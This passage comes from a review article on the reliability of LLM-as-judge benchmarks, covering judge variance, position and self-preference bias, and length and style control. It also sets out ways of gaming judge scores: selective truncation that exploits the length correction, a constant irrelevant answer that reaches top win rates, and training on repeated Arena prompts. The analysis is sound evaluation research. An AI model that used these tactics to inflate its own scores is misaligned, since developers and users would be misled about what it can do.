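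Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, measured the random part for a newer judge, GPT-4.1. Yorke had it compare answers from two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini, to the 500 programming and mathematics prompts in version 2 of Arena-Hard. The judge ran three times on the same answers, with identical instructions and at temperature zero, the setting that removes deliberate randomness. Between runs, the verdict (win, loss or tie) changed on an average of 21.2% of prompts, while the overall score moved by only about one point. Of the 105 verdicts that changed between the first two runs, 56 moved towards GPT-4.1 mini and 49 away from it.

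Most of these changes happened where the judge had little preference. When it had called a tie, the result changed on 43% of reruns, compared with about 5% when it had a strong preference. The changes matter less for a benchmark that averages 500 verdicts, although one point was still enough to move GPT-4.1 mini between 7th and 11th place among 28 models. They are a bigger problem for developers who use single verdicts as training labels.

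Yorke also tried telling the judge to put accurate claims, code and calculations first, even if the other answer was more helpful. Results differed from the default on 26.9% of prompts, 6.7 percentage points more than reruns alone would produce, but the overall score fell by only half a point, well within the margin of error. Instructions might still be able to make a judge give more weight to accuracy. GPT-4.1 may already have put accuracy first on technical prompts, or the two models being compared may have made about as many mistakes as each other, and a test with one pair of models can't rule out either explanation.

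### Invariance and sensitivity

A judge can give consistent verdicts and still miss differences that matter. Most studies of bias change something irrelevant, such as the formatting, and check that the verdict stays the same. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, point out that a complete test must also change something relevant and check that the verdict changes.

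They call the two properties invariance ($S$) and sensitivity ($R$). If $J(x)$ is the judge's verdict on a text and $Tx$ is the text after an edit, then

$$S = P\big(J(x) = J(Tx)\big) \qquad R = P\big(J(x) \neq J(Tx)\big)$$

where $S$ covers edits that should leave the verdict alone and $R$ covers edits that should change it. A judge that gave every text the same verdict would have perfect invariance and no sensitivity. A judge that changed its mind after any edit at all would have the opposite profile. Neither would be any use, and a single average of $S$ and $R$ would give both the same score.

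Chen and colleagues asked seven judges whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Suppose a study supports the claim "The method may improve performance in this basin." The table shows four edits of that sentence and how often, on average, the judges changed their verdicts after each kind of edit.

| Edited claim | Kind of edit | Should the verdict change? | How often it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
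| In this basin, the method may improve performance. | reordering | no | 8.4% |
| The method may improve performance in all basins. | stronger quantifier | yes | 44.5% |
| The method may substantially improve performance in this basin. | added intensifier | yes | 23.5% |
| The method improves performance in this basin. | hedge removed | yes | 21.0% |

Three people labelled every edit, and an edit counted only if most of them agreed on whether it overstated the claim. The judges graded each sentence on a scale, and Chen and colleagues chose a pass mark for each judge that kept its invariance at 0.90 or higher. On average, the judges kept their verdicts after 94.5% of the harmless edits and changed them after 31.9% of the edits that overstated the claim.

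The judges reacted to edits that changed the meaning almost six times as often as to harmless ones, but they still missed about two-thirds of the edits that changed the meaning. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, caught 56%, and the worst, Llama 4 Scout, caught 9%. All seven judges were better at noticing when an edit made a claim broader than when it made the claim sound more certain. If they treat chat answers the same way, a model could overstate its certainty and rarely lose a verdict for it.

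The low average also has less worrying causes. A judge may detect a small change but not lower the grade enough to cross the pass mark, especially if it uses only a few grades. The seven judges were mostly small or inexpensive models, so stronger ones might do better.

### Agreement with people and with correct answers

The largest audit of judges so far does include stronger models. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judges in March and April 2026. The answer pairs came from MT-Bench, which has preferences from human experts; JudgeBench, which labels the objectively correct answer; and RewardBench, which marks one answer in each pair as chosen and the other as rejected.

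Their main measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often the judge and the label agree, and $p_e$ is how often they would agree if the judge gave the same mix of verdicts at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

On MT-Bench, the judges agreed with the experts 79% to 85% of the time, but kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but that can't explain all of it. If the three outcomes (a win for either answer or a tie) were equally common, chance agreement would be one in three, and 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. The raw percentage leaves out pairs the experts called ties, so much of the gap probably comes from judges and experts disagreeing about when two answers are equally good.

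The results for seven of the judges show how much depends on the test.

| Judge | Kappa on MT-Bench | Kappa on JudgeBench | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 0.451 | 0.309 | 0.045 |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 0.451 | 0.487 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 0.457 | 0.606 | 0.083 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 0.437 | 0.578 | 0.125 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.004 |
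| Qwen 3 8B (2025) | 0.406 | 0.289 | 0.192 |

Over two years, OpenAI's models barely improved as judges on MT-Bench, but their kappa on JudgeBench doubled. A judge that matches preferences well may still be poor at recognising correct answers. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and second from last on JudgeBench.

JudgeBench also helps explain the 13% penalty for factual errors. GPT-4o-mini, the judge in that experiment, picked the correct answer in only 68% of JudgeBench's pairs, where guessing would get about half, so it could easily have missed many of the inserted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 96%, so the finding that judges forgive factual errors is probably out of date for the strongest judges, at least for errors they can recognise. JudgeBench doesn't show how they would choose between a correct answer and a better-written wrong one.

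A judge can reach some of its agreement with human preferences without understanding the answers, so high agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors on surface features alone, such as length, punctuation and formatting. The predictors matched 67% of MT-Bench's human votes and 62% of RewardBench's labels. Norman and colleagues found almost no relation between length and verdicts among their 21 judges, but under only one set of instructions.

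### Detecting broken constraints

Substance includes compliance as well as correctness. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge picking the better of two answers overall detects that one of them broke an instruction. It used 842 instructions with an average of five constraints each. For each instruction, one model wrote eight answers, and people or programs checked every answer against every constraint. One answer counted as better than another only if it met every constraint the other met and at least one more. Annotators also removed pairs in which the answers differed greatly in style or writing quality, so a judge had few other reasons to prefer one of them.

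The judges were good at recognising constraints that an answer had met but worse at spotting violations. Wen and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which combines the share of real violations that a judge finds with the share of its reported violations that are real. A judge that found 60 of 100 violations and raised 20 false alarms would score 0.67. On violated constraints, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.68, GPT-5.1 scored 0.61 and the open model DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.50, while people who had not worked on the labels scored 0.74. On constraints that the answer had met, the three models and the people all scored between 0.88 and 0.92.

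Missed violations lead to wrong rankings. Wen and colleagues compared rankings using Kendall's correlation, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Gemini 3 Pro reached 0.61, which corresponds to about 80% of pairs in the right order if there are no ties. People reached 0.76, or about 88%.

Those rankings came from judges that checked a list of constraints one at a time. The judges did worse when asked for an overall comparison, as most judged benchmarks do. The correlation fell from 0.57 to 0.51 for Gemini 3 Flash, from 0.40 to 0.29 for DeepSeek V3.2, and from 0.24 to 0.05 for Llama 3.3 70B, which was hardly better than guessing. The REIFE tests from 2024 had left open whether a real checklist would make judges more accurate, and these results show that it does for compliance. They also make a weaker judge's win rate a risky measure of how well a model obeys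 explicit constraints.

On the checklist task, the correlation of the open model GLM-4.6 rose from 0.42 to 0.48 with a majority vote over seven attempts and fell to 0.28 with the reasoning step switched off. All the judges did better on constraints about numbers and format than on ones about style or social situation. They also had more trouble ranking answers from stronger models, which are the answers a benchmark most needs to tell apart.

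*MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness with a finer scale, on which the judge labels each constraint as met, partly met or not met. One of its instructions asks for two sentences without the letter "e". The reply is: "Sunlight glows on a still pond. A fox hops near a lone tree." It has two sentences and good grammar, but "near", "lone" and "tree" break the rule.

A judge's accuracy on this benchmark can be misleading because people labelled 555 of the 653 constraints as met, so a program that always answered "met" would be right 85.0% of the time. The most accurate judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 85.8% of the time, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both fell below 85%. Averaging the F1 scores for the three labels is fairer because it gives failures as much weight as successes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average, 0.64, compared with about 0.31 for always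 answering "met".

The judges had the most trouble with partly met constraints, labelling more of them as met than as partly met. If a user asks for three reasons and an example of each, and the reply gives only two examples, a judge may well label the constraint as met. Reasoning improved the average F1 of every model that Lee and colleagues tested both with and without it, but it made some judges less consistent. Over five runs with randomness switched on, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its label on 3% of constraints without reasoning and 14% with it.

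### Position bias

Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because it comes first or second. Norman and colleagues showed judges each pair of answers in both orders. An unbiased judge would choose the first answer half the time, so they measured how far each judge departed from 50%. Qwen 3 8B had a bias of 0.192, which means it chose the answer in one of the two positions about 69% of the time, if it called no ties. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no bias, at 0.002, while the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash had a bias of 0.125.

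Newer models don't always have less position bias. GPT-5.4's was nearly twice GPT-4o's, although Norman and colleagues tested reasoning models with reasoning switched off, and the results might differ with it on. Repeating the test doesn't reveal the bias. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both had test–retest reliability of about 0.99 because they made the same biased choice each time.

A judge that favors neither position overall can still change its verdict when the answers swap places, as long as the changes go both ways. The typical judge in the audit did so on 9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of JudgeBench pairs. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 13% on MT-Bench to 38% on JudgeBench, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were steadier on JudgeBench, possibly because they could identify the correct answer.

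Using both orders, or a random order, stops position bias from favouring either model, but it doesn't remove the effect. Suppose a judge simply picks the first answer on a fraction $b$ of prompts. Each model wins half of those, so a true win rate of $p$ becomes

$$p' = (1-b)\,p + \frac{b}{2}$$

When $b$ is 30%, a win rate of 70% falls to 64%. The order of the models stays the same, but the gaps between them narrow and become harder to distinguish from sampling error.

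### Self-preference and the link between writing and judging

The best argument for using strong models as judges is that models that write better answers also seem to be better at recognising them. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, ranked 15 models as both writers and judges. Each model answered Arena-Hard's prompts, and GPT-4o compared the answers with a baseline. Each model then judged the same comparisons and was scored on its agreement with GPT-4o. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.97 on Arena-Hard and 0.84 on AlpacaEval, whose prompts are more open-ended.

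To get these figures, Liu and colleagues dropped every comparison on which GPT-4o changed its verdict when the answers swapped places. That removed 51% of the comparisons on Arena-Hard and 58% on AlpacaEval. With all comparisons included, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.74. Dropping the inconsistent verdicts is reasonable, since they are a poor standard for marking other judges, but it means the near-perfect correlation applies to the clearer half of the cases. The models also varied widely in size, which tends to raise any correlation between two abilities.

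Because GPT-4o set the standard for both judging and writing, a model could rank high in both just by resembling GPT-4o. Human votes from Chatbot Arena offer a partial check. Liu and colleagues built AlignEval, a benchmark that ranks models only by how well they judge. Across 23 models, its ranking correlated at 0.86 with Chatbot Arena's when GPT-4o supplied the correct verdicts, and at 0.89 when Claude 3.7 Sonnet did. The link between judging and writing therefore doesn't depend entirely on GPT-4o's verdicts.

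The ranking depends somewhat on which model's verdicts are used as the standard. With GPT-4o's verdicts, an earlier version of GPT-4o beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 80.4 to 70.0. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, Claude 3.5 Sonnet won by 73.9 to 67.0. Chatbot Arena's voters had ranked the two models next to each other. Liu and colleagues describe this as self-preference bias, the tendency of a judge to favour its own answers or those of related models. Strictly, these scores show only that related models make similar judgments, but GPT-4o also ranked its earlier version first of the 23 models when it judged their answers directly, while the voters ranked that version third.

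One explanation for self-preference, which Lee and colleagues cite from earlier research, is that judges give higher scores to text that is predictable to them, and a model's own writing is especially predictable to it. The bias is hard to isolate because a judge may also favour a related model's answer because it is better. Yorke's experiment with GPT-4.1 mini's answers gives a rough check on more recent judges. If GPT-4.1 favoured GPT-4.1 mini, judges from other companies should have scored the smaller model lower. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored it four points lower, but Gemini 2.5 Flash gave it almost the same score as GPT-4.1 did. GPT-4.1 mini was compared with o3-mini, another OpenAI model, so the experiment could reveal only a preference for the more closely related of the two.

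The link between writing and judging may also weaken when quality is hard to check. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asks models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Its 92 pairs were labeled by experienced researchers who discussed their disagreements and felt strongly about their final choices. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time, while Baig and colleagues estimate that a human expert would agree 77% of the time.

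With 92 pairs, guessing would score between 40% and 60% in 95% of attempts, and Fable 5's result is at the edge of that range. The models also didn't write proposals in this test, so it can't show whether better proposal writers are better judges of proposals. But it does show that one of the strongest available models can still be a poor judge of work whose value even experts dispute. Many requests in judged benchmarks, such as those for business plans or advice, present some of the same difficulty.

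## Correcting for length and style, and how far scores can be gamed

Once developers know what a judge prefers, they can adjust a model's answers to suit it, most simply by changing their length. Dubois and colleagues ran the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval with three instructions. With no request about length, its win rate was 50%, because the same model had written the baseline answers. The win rate fell to 22.9% when the model was asked to be as concise as possible while still giving all the necessary information, and rose to 64.3% when it was asked for as much detail as possible.

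That 41-point range is wider than the gap on the same leaderboard between Claude 3 Opus (29.0%) and the far weaker Falcon 7B (2.1%). Asking Claude 2.1 for detail raised its score from 15.7% to 24.4%, just above GPT-4's score without such a request. Length bias, a judge's tendency to prefer an answer because it is longer, could therefore change models' rankings as well as their scores.

### The length-controlled win rate

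Dubois and colleagues wanted to know what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. Their method has two steps. The first fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from three terms, which stand for the model, the length of the answers and the instruction:

$$q = \text{logistic}\Big((\theta_m-\theta_b) + \phi_{m,b}\tanh(d/s) + (\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

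Here $q$ is the predicted probability that the judge prefers the tested model's answer, and $\text{logistic}(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, as in the Bradley–Terry model. The model term is the tested model's general advantage over the baseline. The instruction term accounts for some prompts being harder for the baseline than others. In this term, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of prompt $x$, and the $\psi$ values set how much that difficulty affects each model.

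The length term divides $d$, the difference in length between the two answers, by $s$, the standard deviation of that difference. It then applies the tanh function, which flattens large differences. An answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's gets a value of 0.76, and an answer two standard deviations longer gets only 0.96. The coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$ sets how strongly length affects the verdicts on this model.

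The second step sets the difference in length to zero, which removes the length term, and averages the new predictions over all the prompts:

$$\text{win rate}^{\text{LC}}(m,b) = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{logistic}\big(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)\right]$$

Suppose the model term is −0.4, the length coefficient is 0.8, and the model's answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Ignoring the instruction term, the sum is −0.4 + 0.8 × tanh(1), or about 0.21, which gives a win rate of 55%. Without the length term, the sum is −0.4 and the win rate is 40%, so under this regression the model's lead over the baseline comes from its longer answers.

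The corrected figure still behaves like a win rate. A model compared with itself gets 50%, and if model A gets 40% against B, then B gets 60% against A. Most simpler corrections, such as dividing the win rate by length, lose these properties. Dubois and colleagues estimate the difficulty of the prompts once, from all the models together, and fit everything else separately for each model, so adding a new model doesn't change the existing scores.

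The method can estimate the effect of length only from variation in length. If all of a model's answers were three standard deviations longer than the baseline's, the tanh value would always be close to 1, and the regression could not separate the length term from the model term. A model that gives consistently long answers might therefore keep much of the advantage it gains from length.

### What the correction changed

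The table shows how much four models' win rates changed when Dubois and colleagues asked first for concise answers and then for detailed ones.

| Model | Raw win rate, concise to detailed | Length-controlled win rate, concise to detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% to 64.3% | 41.9% to 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% to 24.6% | 23.0% to 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% to 23.2% | 21.6% to 33.8% |
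| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% to 24.4% | 18.2% to 30.3% |

For GPT-4 Turbo the range shrank from 41 points to about 10, and for Mixtral it almost disappeared. The correction narrowed the range much less for the other two models. Claude 2.1's range went from 15 points to 12, although 12 points is a smaller share of its corrected scores, which were higher. Some length bias may remain, or the concise answers may have left out things that mattered.

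The length correction mostly helped proprietary models, whose answers tended to be short. Claude 3 Opus wrote answers about a third shorter than the baseline's, and its score rose from 29.0% to 40.4%. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 rose 20 places. Open models that had gone through preference training lost the most. A version of Mistral trained with DPO, which wrote answers 28% longer than the baseline's, fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and dropped eight places. The corrected ranking was also closer to Chatbot Arena's.

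Dubois and colleagues suggest that the open models had exploited the benchmark's length bias. The models' developers may not have intended this, since training on preferences that favour long answers would lengthen a model's answers anyway.

### When the longer answer is better

The regression treats the whole effect of length as bias. In the worked example, the model would lose the same 15 points whether its extra text was padding or the steps that made the answer correct. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) gives the example of a reasoning question, where working step by step makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right.

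Padding alone doesn't seem to raise an answer's win rate. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, had GPT-4 Turbo judge altered versions of its own answers against the originals. Repeating an answer three times lowered its win rate below 50%, and so did filling it with broad, unrelated details. Asking for thorough coverage of the relevant points raised the win rate. They conclude that length helps mainly because longer answers usually contain more information. They measured information by how unpredictable the text was, given the instruction.

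They then wrote a prompt asking for detailed, relevant and logical answers, which raised GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate on AlpacaEval from 50% to 70.2% and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 15.5% to 29.9%. These gains don't show that users would have wanted the additional information. In one case from the same study, the user asks whether a tweet is offensive. The judge chose an answer with more than 575 words of reasoning, while people preferred the short one.

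People's preference for longer or shorter answers depends on the task. For the HREF benchmark, Lyu and colleagues collected human verdicts on pairs of answers, and the tested answer was longer than the baseline's in about half of them. On questions about a supplied passage, always picking the shorter answer matched the human verdict 66% of the time, while always picking the longer one matched it 28% of the time. In brainstorming, picking the longer answer did slightly better (50% against 44%). AlpacaEval's correction uses one length coefficient for all of a model's answers, so it probably removes real quality differences on some tasks and leaves length bias on others.

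The effect of length also depends on how long the answers already are. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. One standard deviation of extra length went with 45% higher odds of winning among shorter answers, but only 6% higher odds among longer ones. This is roughly what one would expect if people wanted complete answers and short ones were more often incomplete.

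Hu and colleagues propose a different correction, AdapAlpaca, which compares each answer with a baseline answer of similar length. The judge compares two real answers, so nobody has to predict which it would have preferred. In the tweet example, this correction led the judge to choose the same answer as people did. But AdapAlpaca doesn't penalize needlessly long answers, because it compares them with similarly long ones. The length-controlled win rate doesn't penalize them either, because it estimates only how the answers would compare at equal length.

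Some newer judges may need less correction. Lyu and colleagues found so little length bias in HREF's judge that they left length control out of the benchmark, and the 2026 audit of 21 judges provides similar evidence. If length doesn't affect the verdicts, the regression should estimate a length coefficient near zero and change the score very little.

### Style control

Length is not the only visible difference between answers. In August 2024, LMSYS extended the correction to headers, bold text and lists, and called the result style control. It adds these features to the Bradley–Terry model that ranks models on Chatbot Arena:

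$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \text{logistic}\Big(\beta_A-\beta_B+\sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big)$$

The strengths $\beta$ become the style-controlled scores. Each $z_k$ is the standardised relative difference in one feature, $(A-B)/(A+B)$. The relative difference is 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens (words or pieces of words), and 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens. AlpacaEval's formula would treat both pairs alike because it uses the absolute difference, which is 20 tokens in each. Style control also uses the same coefficients $\gamma_k$ for every model, while AlpacaEval fits a separate one for each.

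Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, which means an answer one standard deviation longer had about 28% higher odds of winning. The coefficients for lists, headers and bold text were all about 0.03 or lower. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, because long answers tend to contain more lists. Controlling for all four features moved GPT-4o mini down from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

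*RSI Arena* (2026) reports that Arena's leaderboard has used style control by default since May 2025, and it applies the same method to its own votes. The correction can depend heavily on the votes used. Between the first and second stages of voting in *RSI Arena*, the coefficient for bold text fell from 0.22 to about zero, and the coefficient for length rose from 0.17 to 0.39. The uncertainty ranges are wide, so some of this is chance.

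Li and colleagues added style control to Arena-Hard-Auto and tried to raise scores by changing how models wrote. The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 70B, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

| Instruction to the model | Original score | Style-controlled score |
|---|---|---|
| Explain in as much detail as possible | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| Use as much markdown formatting as possible | 44.9 | 34.9 |
| No special instruction | 44.5 | 41.7 |
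| Be chatty | 44.3 | 39.5 |
| Never use markdown | 37.5 | 39.9 |

Asking the model for detail raised its score by nine points before the correction and lowered it by two afterward. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash showed the same pattern, and after the correction all three models scored highest with no special instruction. The experiment supports the claim that four simple instructions no longer help, which is narrower than Li and colleagues' conclusion that developers can't game the corrected scores through length or markdown.

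The markdown result also suggests that style control can overcorrect. Asking Llama for more markdown raised its score by only 0.4 points, yet after style control that version scored almost seven points below the ordinary one. The heavy formatting may have made the answers worse in ways the original score didn't reflect, but it is at least as likely that the correction deducted points for formatting the judge hadn't rewarded.

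### What style control leaves out

A regression can only correct for the features it includes. Arena's *Sentiment Control* added the number of emoji and the tone of the answer, as labelled by Gemini 2.0 Flash. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Controlling for tone and emoji as well as formatting lowered Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, and raised Claude 3.7. Arena warns that friendlier answers may also be better.

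Zilinskas and colleagues found that answers with a more varied vocabulary were also more likely to win the French votes. They measured variety as the share of distinct words in each stretch of 50 words, which is almost unrelated to total length. An increase of one standard deviation in variety was associated with 17% higher odds of winning, enough to raise an even chance to about 54%. The figure for bold text was 11%. These estimates control for which model wrote the answer and for the other features, but they are still correlations. A varied vocabulary may mean that the answer is specific to its subject.

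Bold text lost most of its advantage in longer conversations. The odds of winning were 16% higher with bold text when people voted after a single exchange, but only 3% higher after several. The advantage of varied vocabulary hardly changed. This pattern would make sense if bold text mainly impressed people who skimmed, but users chose when to continue a conversation, so the two groups of votes may differ in other ways.

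Correcting for all 13 features moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. In July 2026, even the simpler control on Compar:IA's live leaderboard lifted GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and dropped Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. Anyone who already believes that GPT-5.3 is the better model would see both moves as improvements.

Zilinskas and colleagues tested that impression against the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Across the 38 models they could match, the raw ranking's correlation with the index was 0.72, compared with 0.70 after controlling for formatting and 0.64 after controlling for everything. The small drop from formatting control is well within the margin of error, and neither GPT-5.3 nor Mistral Medium was among the 38 models. Still, if style control mainly removed bias, the correlation would probably have risen at least slightly. Determining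 how much of what style control removes is bias would take more than the votes. It would require an experiment that changes the presentation of an answer and keeps its content fixed.

*Review Arcade* (2026) comes close to such an experiment, though it studied AI reviewers of scientific papers instead of chat benchmarks. A model revised each paper ten times and was instructed not to make profound changes to the content. The reviewer's score rose for 36% of the papers and fell for 22%. So light editing can raise a judge's score, but not reliably. Some of the edits restructured the papers substantially, which may have made them better for human readers too.

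Style control on a leaderboard addresses only invariance (whether scores stay the same when only style changes), not sensitivity (whether scores change when substance does). Correcting a judge's scores for length and markdown won't reveal errors the judge can't recognise. For judges of research ideas, *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) adds a third measure: how often the judge picks the stronger idea when the weaker one is better presented.

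### Deliberate manipulation

The length correction can itself be gamed. Someone could cut most of a model's answers to a few characters and leave intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. Because the model would then win whenever the lengths matched, a simple regression would predict a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7%, but the corrected one was 25.9%. They now penalise large length coefficients, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model before attributing them to length. This cut the manipulated score to 12.2% and made almost no difference to the scores of models whose answers had not been manipulated.

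Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* that giving the same irrelevant answer to every prompt could reach top scores, including an 86.5% length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto. Anyone who read the answers would have noticed, so this is mainly a danger when people trust a score without reading them.

According to SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena*, version 2 of Arena-Hard-Auto has 500 new difficult prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts, uses GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as judges, and offers style control. New prompts make old training data less useful, and a stronger judge may be harder to fool. Neither change guarantees that the judge will reject an answer written to manipulate it, so designers would have to test that separately.

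### Test prompts in training data

Developers can also inflate scores unintentionally. AlpacaEval's prompts are public, and Lyu and colleagues cite earlier work that found a significant portion of them in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. A developer who trains a model on such a collection may unknowingly train it on the test prompts.

On a ground-truth benchmark, this kind of contamination lets a model memorise the correct answers. A judged benchmark has no answer key, but a model can still be trained on the exact prompts, perhaps with example answers from the baseline model or another model that the judge favours. Correcting the score for length would not remove the advantage this gives.

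HREF avoids this by keeping its test prompts private. Developers can use a separate public set of 430 prompts while they work on a model, and the two sets rank models almost identically, with a Spearman correlation of 0.98. But outsiders can't inspect the private prompts, so they have to trust the institute that runs the test.

Some Chatbot Arena prompts are repeats, so the benchmark is less protected from gaming than its steady supply of user-written prompts suggests. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined about 197,000 single-turn conversations from November 2024 to April 2025. Of the prompts from December, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, and counting near-duplicates raised the figure to 9%. Developers who served their own models to the Arena could also collect every prompt sent to those models, while others could often request only a fifth.

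To find out how much such data could help, the same study trained three copies of a seven-billion-parameter model, varying only how much of the training data came from Arena conversations. GPT-4o then judged their answers to Arena-Hard's prompts against those of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Share of training data from the Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
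| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the MMLU score fell slightly. *The Leaderboard Illusion* treats this as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the model had adapted to the Arena's prompts without improving more broadly. MMLU alone is weak evidence for that, because it tests academic knowledge, and a model could become much more helpful in conversation without learning new facts. The experiment also doesn't separate memorising repeated prompts from learning to handle the kinds of request that Arena users make. Learning to handle those requests would be a real improvement for Arena users, but the win rate would still be a misleading guide to how the model compares with others on different work.

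## Agreement with human votes

Developers of judged benchmarks usually defend them by showing that they rank models in almost the same order as Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two anonymous answers. The correlations published with the benchmarks were very high. Later measurements found lower correlations, and in these IFEval, which uses no judge, correlates with Chatbot Arena as strongly as the best judged benchmarks do.

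### The correlations at release

In 2024, Dubois and colleagues compared AlpacaEval with the Arena's ranking of 38 models. Correcting for response length raised the Spearman correlation from 0.94 to 0.98, the highest they knew of for any automatic benchmark. The evidence that the correction improved agreement is weaker than it may appear, since a gain this large would turn up about 7% of the time even if the correction made no difference (p = 0.07).

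Arena-Hard-Auto's headline correlation of 98.6% with human votes comes from a favourable comparison. Li and colleagues used 20 models, applied style control to both the benchmark and the human votes, and counted only votes on hard English prompts, the kind the benchmark contains. Without style control on the benchmark, the correlation was 94.9%. It was 93.2% against the Arena's ordinary English ranking, with no style control on either side.

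Length-controlled AlpacaEval had a correlation of 91.9% in that last comparison, well below the 98% its developers had reported the same year. The choice of models probably explains much of the gap. Li and colleagues used the 20 highest-ranked models that were on both leaderboards, and correlations are lower when the models are closer in ability.

The choice of judge affected the correlation even more. With the same prompts and models, Arena-Hard-Auto's correlation with the ordinary ranking was 95.2% with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, 77.0% with Claude 3 Opus and 70.5% with Llama 3 70B. Combining the verdicts of GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini raised the correlation to 96.5%.

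### The 2025 re-measurement

Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2025 with 23 models and the Arena's style-controlled ranking from 18 April of that year.

| Benchmark | Spearman correlation reported in 2024 | Spearman correlation in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, raw | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, raw | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, style-controlled | 0.99 | 0.88 |
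| IFEval (loose score) | – | 0.92 |

With only 23 models, the 2025 figures are uncertain. The rough 95% intervals are 0.47 to 0.89 for length-controlled AlpacaEval and 0.78 to 0.96 for the raw Arena-Hard-Auto score. AlpacaEval's agreement with human votes fell too much to be chance, while that of Arena-Hard-Auto's raw score hardly changed. Some of AlpacaEval's errors were large. Its length-controlled ranking put Gemini 1.5 Flash first of the 23 models, while voters ranked it ninth, and put Llama 3.1 405B 13th, while voters ranked it fifth.

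Liu and colleagues think the likely reason is that the newer models are stronger and so harder to rank. Gao and colleagues had already found that agreement drops when models are close in ability. They counted only pairs of models that the human votes clearly separated, then narrowed the set to pairs whose Arena ratings differed by no more than about 40 points. With GPT-4o judging answers to AlpacaEval's prompts, Kendall's correlation was about 0.25 lower for the narrower set, which means roughly 12 more pairs in every 100 were in the wrong order.

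To see how small a 40-point difference is, it helps to know the Arena's scale. The Arena converts its Bradley–Terry strengths to the scale used for chess ratings, on which a model that leads by $\Delta$ points should win a share of votes equal to

$$P = \frac{1}{1+10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

A 40-point lead gives 56%. Voters themselves would choose the worse model's answer 44% of the time.

Closeness can't be the whole explanation, though. The 23 models ranged from 10th to 119th on the Arena and included GPT-3.5 Turbo and a model with two billion parameters. Other benchmarks reached 0.9 on the same sample.

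The human ranking had also changed to correct for answer length and heavy formatting, which should reduce its agreement with benchmarks whose judges reward them. If this explained the lower agreement, the corrected versions of AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard-Auto should have matched the human ranking better than the raw versions, but both matched it slightly worse.

A third possibility is that the judges and prompts were out of date. When Liu and colleagues replaced GPT-4 Turbo with GPT-4o as the judge on Arena-Hard's prompts, the correlation stayed at 0.91. For AlpacaEval, the old prompts seem more likely to be the problem than the old judge. Strong models may answer many of its demo-style prompts about equally well, which leaves the judge to decide on style. Developers also had more than a year to tune their models to the benchmark, and nobody has separated these effects.

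### A high correlation without a judge

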